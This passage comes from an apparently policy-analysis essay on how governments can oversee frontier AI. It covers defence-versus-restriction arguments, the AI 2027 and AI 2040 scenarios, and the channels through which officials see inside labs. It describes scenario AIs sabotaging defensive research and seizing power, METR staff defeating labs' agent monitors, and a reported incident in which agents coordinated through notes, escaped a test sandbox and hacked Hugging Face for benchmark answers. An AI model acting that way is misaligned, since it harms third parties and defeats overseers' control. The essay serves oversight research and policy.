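- It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

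The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rate a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider chip export controls modest. Licensing developers and restricting open-weight models would be far more drastic, and they think these measures would still not keep dangerous capabilities from the public for long, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear nonproliferation could control, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions as models became cheaper to train.

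Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience is the better approach, but they acknowledge that governments mostly aren't investing in it. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and find money, agencies to work together, and somebody to get warnings and advice to thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies. They write that "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have hobbled state capacity in the United States. Restricting AI companies is politically easier because the president can do it alone, perhaps with the Defense Production Act, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.

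This admission weakens the third step of their original argument, because extra time helps only if institutions use it. The weakness is slight for jobs and productivity, where a government that takes ten years to respond may still be early, but it is serious for misuse. If dangerous capabilities reach the public a few months after the labs have them, hospitals and grid operators have a few months to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a government that would struggle to help them in that time.

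They can still argue that nonproliferation would do worse, because it also needs a capable state and one breakthrough that made training cheap could undo it. Companies and security researchers also did much of the work of making the internet safer, so resilience doesn't depend on the government alone. But they also say that ordering a company to do something is one of the few things the American government can do easily. A few months' delay by executive order might be worthwhile if somebody used the time to repair hospital software. They concede roughly the same about testing before release.

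The normal-technology view therefore assumes that governments will have time and broad administrative competence, rather than effective oversight of frontier labs. Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States lacks that competence. Their view of government is now more a recommendation than a prediction.

Governments can also have time in a scenario without having to do much. In "Plateau", a scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures* by the European think tank CFG, the technology itself stalls. Models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, a shortage of data limits progress, and Europe builds on smaller, cheaper, open models while American investment dries up. Models have not remained that weak at reasoning. By the summer of 2026, AI regularly made breakthroughs in mathematics and was superhuman at many aspects of software development, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret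 recommendations for AI policy*.

### Buterin's defences

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives defenders much less time. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he responds to the race ending as written. In that ending, the AI releases a dozen engineered diseases in major cities in mid-2030. They spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors. Buterin objects that AI has already cured cancer and ageing in this scenario, yet nobody has used the same technology to protect people from infection.

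Buterin proposes several layers of biological defence. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Automatic tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so the defences would bring that number down to about one or below, where an outbreak stops growing. The calculation works only if nearly everybody has the protection. He also proposes sensors that continually sequence genetic material from the environment, to detect a new virus before anybody falls ill.

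Buterin argues that these measures only need to make an attack likely to at least partly fail, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would then have good reason not to risk one. He concedes that the measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules), but he thinks these would kill too slowly or messily for a sudden victory.

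He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. He argues that an attacker with exclusive use of a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage in the short term, but that if everyone has such tools, developers can find bugs before they release software, which favours defence in the long run. His evidence for this is thin, since it is a trend of falling bug rates from a survey he had an AI research tool carry out. His stronger argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they would be much less impressive than *AI 2027* makes them.

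To protect people from manipulation, Buterin wants them to get their information from more varied sources and to have their own AI, which runs on their device, serves their interests and warns them of scams and propaganda. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for false rumours and dangerous links. Since universal adoption would take too long, he suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who would make the critical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about manipulation, predicting that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

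Buterin says much more about what to build than about who should pay for it. Software firms would secure their own code, and he sees a commercial market for protection against scams. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. He supports public AI projects so that the people who run infrastructure have the tools to act quickly. But he doesn't estimate the cost of clean air or virus monitoring, or name an agency to provide them. Both benefit everybody, including people who don't pay, so governments would probably have to fund much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have long underinvested in several areas, including pandemic prevention.

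Buterin's defences depend mostly on local coordination. He sets three conditions for them to save more than a few hobbyists: the leading AI must not control all the police and other forces that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack every country's or city's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. A city could meet part of the first condition by running its own security on open-source software. He fears that governments will "get lazy" and all rely on one supplier, such as the data-analysis company Palantir.

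Alongside these defences, he asks for more conventional oversight, with transparency rules for labs and an international treaty on the most advanced AI hardware to slow development. He regards organisations close to the military as the main source of risk and expects them to push for exemptions, which he says "must not be allowed". Only a strong state could refuse its own armed forces. But his defences are there partly in case such control fails, so his argument doesn't depend entirely on the treaty.

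### Would the same AIs build the defences?

Kokotajlo first replies that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal personal assistant to install. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, extends the point to other defensive technologies. By 2030 the best AIs are allied with one another and produce nearly all advanced technology. If a particular filter or vaccine would prevent their takeover, they can fail to invent it or design a version that doesn't work.

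Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks an AI would find it hard to hide its sabotage of defensive work. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be a sign of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Davidson doubts a company would go to so much trouble, but he is still more optimistic than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo replies that OpenAI could be doing far more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that outside experts could easily list ten good measures it hasn't taken. Nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, he argues, because reasonable people disagree about what OpenAI ought to do. An AI could likewise fund defensive projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop it.

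Lukas Finnveden objected that if all of OpenBrain's staff demanded these defences, it would be more like the whole US government and civil society pressuring a company than a few campaigners doing so. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which leaders trust Agent-5 and only a few employees are worried. The disagreement is then about whether the people in charge would become suspicious soon enough, which is also the difference between the two endings of *AI 2027*.

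They also disagree about speed. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Davidson thinks six months matters little, because even a hostile AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defenders act in time. He asks why, if defensive AI naturally keeps up, nobody had already built one that talks people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce.

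Buterin's best answer is to build defences early. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps already exist, and a filter installed in 2026 doesn't depend on the loyalty of an AI trained in 2029. Building early helps most with disease and less with hacking and manipulation, where the defender needs an AI nearly as good as the attacker's. For those threats, Buterin wants to prevent any one project from getting so far ahead. He writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds" where one actor has a large lead, so he favours spreading the technology widely and opposes racing to beat China. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, perhaps an algorithm that has the same effect as a hundred times more computing power. Its discoverer uses it to find all the other improvements first and then takes over everything.

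Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that building one dominant AI and trusting it to be good is a dangerous plan. But he doubts that society can always protect potential victims instead of restraining the attacker. He notes that people deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't all wear body armour. He also challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario, and predicted that it would run into trouble when somebody had to build the trustworthy assistants, because by the time anyone could, in 2028, OpenBrain's AIs might already be undermining them.

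Buterin's argument assumes a state that carries out public works, buys its technology from many suppliers and keeps any one lab from dominating. It doesn't assume that officials can tell whether a frontier model is safe. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president does almost the opposite of what Buterin recommends by merging six projects into one.

### Plan A and the inspectors it needs

*AI 2040: Plan A* stipulates cooperation that the other accounts need but leave uncertain. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue about five options, which Kokotajlo went through in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare.

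| Option | What the United States does | What the state must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | Races as fast as it can | Nothing new |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China | Restrain its own labs briefly |
| Plan B | Slows down and also holds China back, by strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Restrain its own labs, and find and damage China's projects |
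| Plan A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify | Inspect the other country's data centres, admit its inspectors, and enforce shared limits |
| Plan S | Agrees with China to shut large-scale AI research down | Find any such research and stop it |

Under Plan A, the agreement starts with chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, so the two governments put inspectors in the factories and tell the companies to supply only licensed customers. The governments trace the chips already in use through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks this would find 98.5 per cent of them. The governments then move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors can check the other's activities. Kokotajlo would add auditors from neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.

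The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers, and most conversations would stay about as private as they are now. Slow connections between the chips would make it very inefficient to train a new model there. Research data centres, where companies train models and run experiments, would be open to practically everyone. Anybody could rent computing power inside them, experiment on a half-trained model or request the code behind it. The model weights and some of the data would stay secret. To prevent the weights from being smuggled out, each site would be limited to sending about one megabyte per second to the outside world, or 32 terabytes a year, and the public would get a copy of everything sent.

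The two governments would also have to enforce a ceiling on AI capabilities, which they would raise together, and bans on particular lines of research. In the mid-2030s they would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on alignment. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they might also limit economic growth to perhaps one doubling a year.

If the deal broke down, both countries would have far more computing power than at the start. Kokotajlo's team roughly guesses that a hundred times more would make AI research ten times faster. Each government would therefore have a switch that destroys the new data centres. In case someone sabotaged the switches, Kokotajlo suggests that America build its centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's centres in a conflict, so each would destroy its own first.

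Despite this inspection and enforcement, the authors have little faith in regulators' judgement. Kokotajlo says officials are few, may lack expertise and may come under the companies' influence. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* says that when only a few officials can see the evidence, they have to consult the regulated companies' employees, who have a massive conflict of interest. The president in *AI 2027* was in this position when he asked OpenBrain whether its AIs were loyal. Plan A would let academics, rival companies and the courts examine the evidence too.

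Secret projects would learn from this openness. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47 per cent if auditors published edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay on a sealed site. It still favours full transparency, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects.

Of the three accounts, only Plan A assumes effective oversight of frontier development. It requires governments to observe and enforce far more than they do now. The public would share the work of judging, but governments would still have to decide what to ban.

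Some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years, which looks ambitious. Fist and colleagues report that no technology for verifying AI agreements is mature and that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. Without such technology, they warn, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Plan S would be simpler to check, since inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was doing large-scale research, not that each experiment was safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes this kind of halt, acknowledges that a halt would also give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and hurt industry and financial markets.

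One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and asked why a government so alarmed by AI companies wouldn't take them over. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario should have included serious domestic regulation before the agreement with China, because a country that already had good rules at home would find the agreement easier to reach. He put the chance of something like Plan A at 18 per cent, up from 15 per cent before an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked an outside company.

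Another dispute is whether chip controls would be enough. A commenter discussing the plan in the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that governments should also restrict what researchers may share, because they might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but thought they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

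Even if the agreement works, it would last only for a limited time. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026. He also assumes that China would cheat as much as it could and hide the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors had missed. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that much computing power would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the two governments would have about that long to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

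## What a government can see inside an AI lab

*Plan A* would put inspectors inside every large data centre. In 2026, officials depend on looser arrangements: voluntary company tests, reports required by a few laws, private evaluators, employees who come forward, and subpoenas. In the fast-takeover scenarios, the danger comes from AI systems deployed inside the company, so it matters a great deal whether these arrangements cover internal deployment and what they let the company withhold.

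### Tests that companies volunteer for

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give US AISI access to major new models before and after public release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its testers share their findings with the company. The company chooses which version to hand over and when, and no law requires it to hand over any. UK AISI also relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

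This channel depends on a company planning to release a model. Companies have sometimes given both institutes versions that the public never saw, but a promise to have models tested before release doesn't cover a model that the company intends to keep to itself. OpenBrain exploits a gap like this in *AI 2027*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate way to manage risk because models can be dangerous before public deployment.

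President Trump added another voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can use the model to better secure critical infrastructure.

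Every step that involves a company is optional. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. Its threshold concerns only hacking. A model that greatly accelerated AI research would probably be good at hacking too, since both require programming, but the benchmark wouldn't measure the acceleration. The officials in *AI 2027* likewise overlook Agent-2's effect on AI research when they see it as a cyberweapon.

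Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models first. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

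The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework document, its metrics or the date companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others went to the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework.

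The public knows about the framework's contents only through unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan (2026) compiled in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Officials from several agencies would share the review. Representative Lori Trahan objected that such oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

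Companies are reportedly supposed to submit a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible, not an early checkpoint saved partway through development. This makes sense for testing, because safeguards change until the last weeks and officials want to examine what customers will get. But it is a poor way to observe a lab, because if officials had received GPT-4 only 30 days before launch, they would have missed the first five of the six months it spent inside OpenAI.

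One reported provision does affect internal deployment. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees would have only limited use of it. The lab might therefore have to do its research with an older model for up to a month. But the restriction would begin only after the company decided to submit the model, and a lab that wanted the model mainly for research would have another reason not to submit it.

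### Reports that the law requires

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main compulsory reports on frontier models now go to two American states and the European Union.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable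 schedule they choose.

The duty to provide that summary is one of the few legal duties that apply directly to internal deployment. But the company writes both the summary and the underlying assessment, the summary can be three months out of date, and the office that receives it mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. In the documents they publish, companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed, give a reason, and keep the full version for five years.

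SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement but allows only 72 hours, and developers send the reports to an office in the state's financial regulator.

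IFP, the think tank that published the recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, notes that the frameworks under both state laws must cover internally deployed models. But neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific to automated AI research, such as how much of the work AI does or how often a person checks it. A company could therefore double its research speed and comply fully with both laws without giving regulators any figure that showed the change.

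The European Union's AI Act applies earlier, during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 computing operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test the model. It must keep trade secrets confidential, and it can fine a company that refuses a formal request.

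These duties attach to models that a company places on the European market. According to one of the Act's recitals, a model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether AI research is such a process. A lab could argue that its automated researcher is a tool for its own staff, and the Commission could reply that the researcher builds the models the lab sells. Until somebody settles the question, a lab with a purely internal model has a plausible reason to report nothing about it to the Commission.

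California may forward incident reports to the federal government, but none of these laws requires information to go directly to the president or the security officials who make the decisions in *AI 2027*. Those decision-makers would depend on a state emergency office or a foreign regulator to recognise important information and pass it on, which would add to the delay in detecting and understanding a danger.

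### What outside evaluators have obtained

Private evaluators have had a closer view than these reporting duties provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could study the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the labs. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff tried to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

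Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might agree to this. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but some of the information this requires would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. In October the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

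METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them.

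METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup.

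Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions withheld confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, Brinsa reports. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

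An official who reads the published assessment learns no more from it than any other reader. Another document, the risk report that Anthropic issued in August, shows how much this matters. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

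Outside reviewers had been useful on this subject before. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of the company's staff. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. A government that had accepted the report would have been relying on an argument that an informed reviewer found weak.

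METR's experience also suggests that a government inspector with similar access could tell officials that research was accelerating, but might not be able to tell them by how much until the figure was out of date. METR's experienced evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't rule out a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI. In the twelve weeks between METR's first day there and publication, Anthropic's models improved by about as much as they once would have in 24 weeks, if METR's central estimate is right.

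### Employees who come forward

Employees can report on any stage of development, including work that no tester or regulator has heard of. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for safety risks who report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. This partly solves a problem that Wasil and colleagues identified, which is that a worried employee doesn't know whom to call. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

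The law protects only some employees, and only when they report to certain recipients. It might not cover an engineer who works on training but has no responsibility for safety, or a researcher who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR, because the law does not list evaluators as recipients. A slow acceleration of research would be hard to report under the law if there were no obvious danger or violation yet.

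A dispute at OpenAI showed how contentious contact with evaluators can become. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

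The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts overlap, because staff can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The dispute therefore depends on what the researchers passed on and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, which outsiders can't settle without seeing the messages. Whoever is right, the case matters for other evaluations, because evaluators learn much of what they know from conversations with staff. If employees become unsure what they may say, an evaluator may not learn which documents to request,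 even though it will still get the ones it asks for.

### Subpoenas and invitations

Governments can use subpoenas to get information from AI labs without their voluntary cooperation. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency had opened its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

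The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. The process starts when the agency suspects that a company has misled or harmed consumers, and the information goes to the agency's investigators. A company can withhold legally privileged material and ask the agency to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the agency has to go to court. The agency can demand documents about internal deployment if they are relevant to the suspected violation. For example, if a company told customers that its safeguards were sound, its records of an internal failure could be relevant.

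But an investigator has to know roughly what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information before they can compel any. That problem is less severe here because the FTC already knows which companies to question and has public incidents to ask about. It would be worse for an internal model that has caused no known harm. Subpoenas also provide information only after the fact. Learning in the autumn what a lab knew in the spring helps with liability and future rules, but it is too late for an official deciding whether to stop a training run.

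Congress can also issue subpoenas, but it often begins with requests that a company can refuse. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about an intrusion at another company (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley then invited Altman to testify before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Altman declined (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

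### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The incident behind Hawley's questions tested nearly all of these channels at once. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

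Nolan relays an account that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. The first signs came inside the company in early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents exchanged partial exploits and divided up the work. The model was not up for release and nobody had been hurt, so officials had no channel that would have told them about this.

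About two months later, the agents escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's disclosure, as summarised in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They were looking for the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 separate actions.

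Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools. By then it had concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models.

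Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had detected it. In Nolan's account, the earliest notice to officials is therefore the victim's crime report, made before OpenAI had linked the attack to its models. Nolan does not date the report or mention a separate warning to CAISI or the White House. OpenAI later disclosed the incident publicly and said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted research access to it.

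Officials heard about the incident within days because the agents happened to attack a company with good security, which chose to report them. None of the formal channels for observing frontier models produced that first notice. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The voluntary framework wasn't ready until August, and it would not have covered a prototype with no launch date. If the models had stolen the answers from a less watchful target, or had stayed on OpenAI's own servers, only OpenAI's staff could have raised the alarm.

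The later reconstruction depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the attack was coordinated by roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified when the senators held their hearing without Altman. The introduction to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

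The publicity prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose, by early August, that their models had also broken into outside systems during security tests. The contractor that ran Meta's test attributed both cases to badly configured test environments and stressed that Meta's model had not escaped from a sealed environment. The disclosures suggest that the OpenAI case was less exceptional than it had seemed. They also show how much officials had to rely on companies' willingness to report their own incidents.

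### Proposals for seeing automated research

IFP would like companies to publish much more about how they automate research, including how staff numbers and AI use change over time, the size and complexity of the tasks they delegate to AI, how often a person reviews each kind of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. It also asks for the gap in performance between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells. Together these figures would show whether a lab had a model that nobody outside had seen and that was better at research than any of its staff.

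IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the written specifications of how models should behave. Companies could therefore withhold the most revealing numbers. In the METR assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the assumption that rivals would learn something useful from it. IFP argues that secrecy about this information is mostly unnecessary, because all the leading labs in America and China probably know the general technical facts already, and because the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns.

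Confidential reports to the government would avoid much of this disagreement, and two bills in Congress would require them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This test is unusual because it concerns what a model can do for the lab, whether or not the lab plans to release it. The developer would still judge whether its own model had met the test.

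To check such judgements, IFP proposes that CAISI place staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal deployments and each company's handling of risk. This would give the government permanent access roughly like the access METR had at Anthropic. A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, would strengthen protection nationwide for employees who report dangers or violations, to give officials a source other than the company's management.

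Governments currently get most of their information about a frontier model near or after its release. The European Union learns of a large training run if the developer intends to sell the model there, and California receives a company-written summary of internal risks. Officials can learn more about training and internal deployment only if a company consents, an employee decides to speak, or an investigator becomes suspicious.

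| Channel | Training | Internal deployment | Shortly before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements | Unseen unless the company offers | Unseen unless the company offers | Testers can use the model | Testers can use the model |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Developer may ask whether a model qualifies | Unseen until the company submits the model | Up to 30 days' access, if the company agrees | No further access specified |
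| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unseen | Published frameworks, plus risk summaries in California | Little beyond the published framework | Model report and narrowly defined incidents |
| EU AI Act | Notice of models above the computing threshold | Disputed for purely internal models | Risk assessment and documentation | Serious incidents, documents and tests on demand |
| Outside evaluators | By invitation, with redactions | By invitation, with redactions | By invitation | Public models, plus company data by invitation |
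| Whistleblowers | If an employee comes forward | If an employee comes forward | If an employee comes forward | If an employee comes forward |
| Subpoenas | Afterwards, if investigators know what to ask | Afterwards, if investigators know what to ask | Rarely in time | Main use, once harm or deception is suspected |

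## Government staff, money and model access for judging AI systems

Officials can have access to a model and still be unable to judge it. In *AI 2027*, the White House hears about each new model early but can't tell whether the AIs are loyal. To judge a model, a government needs specialists, equipment, secret knowledge, time, and leaders who will listen to unwelcome findings.

### What testers need besides the model

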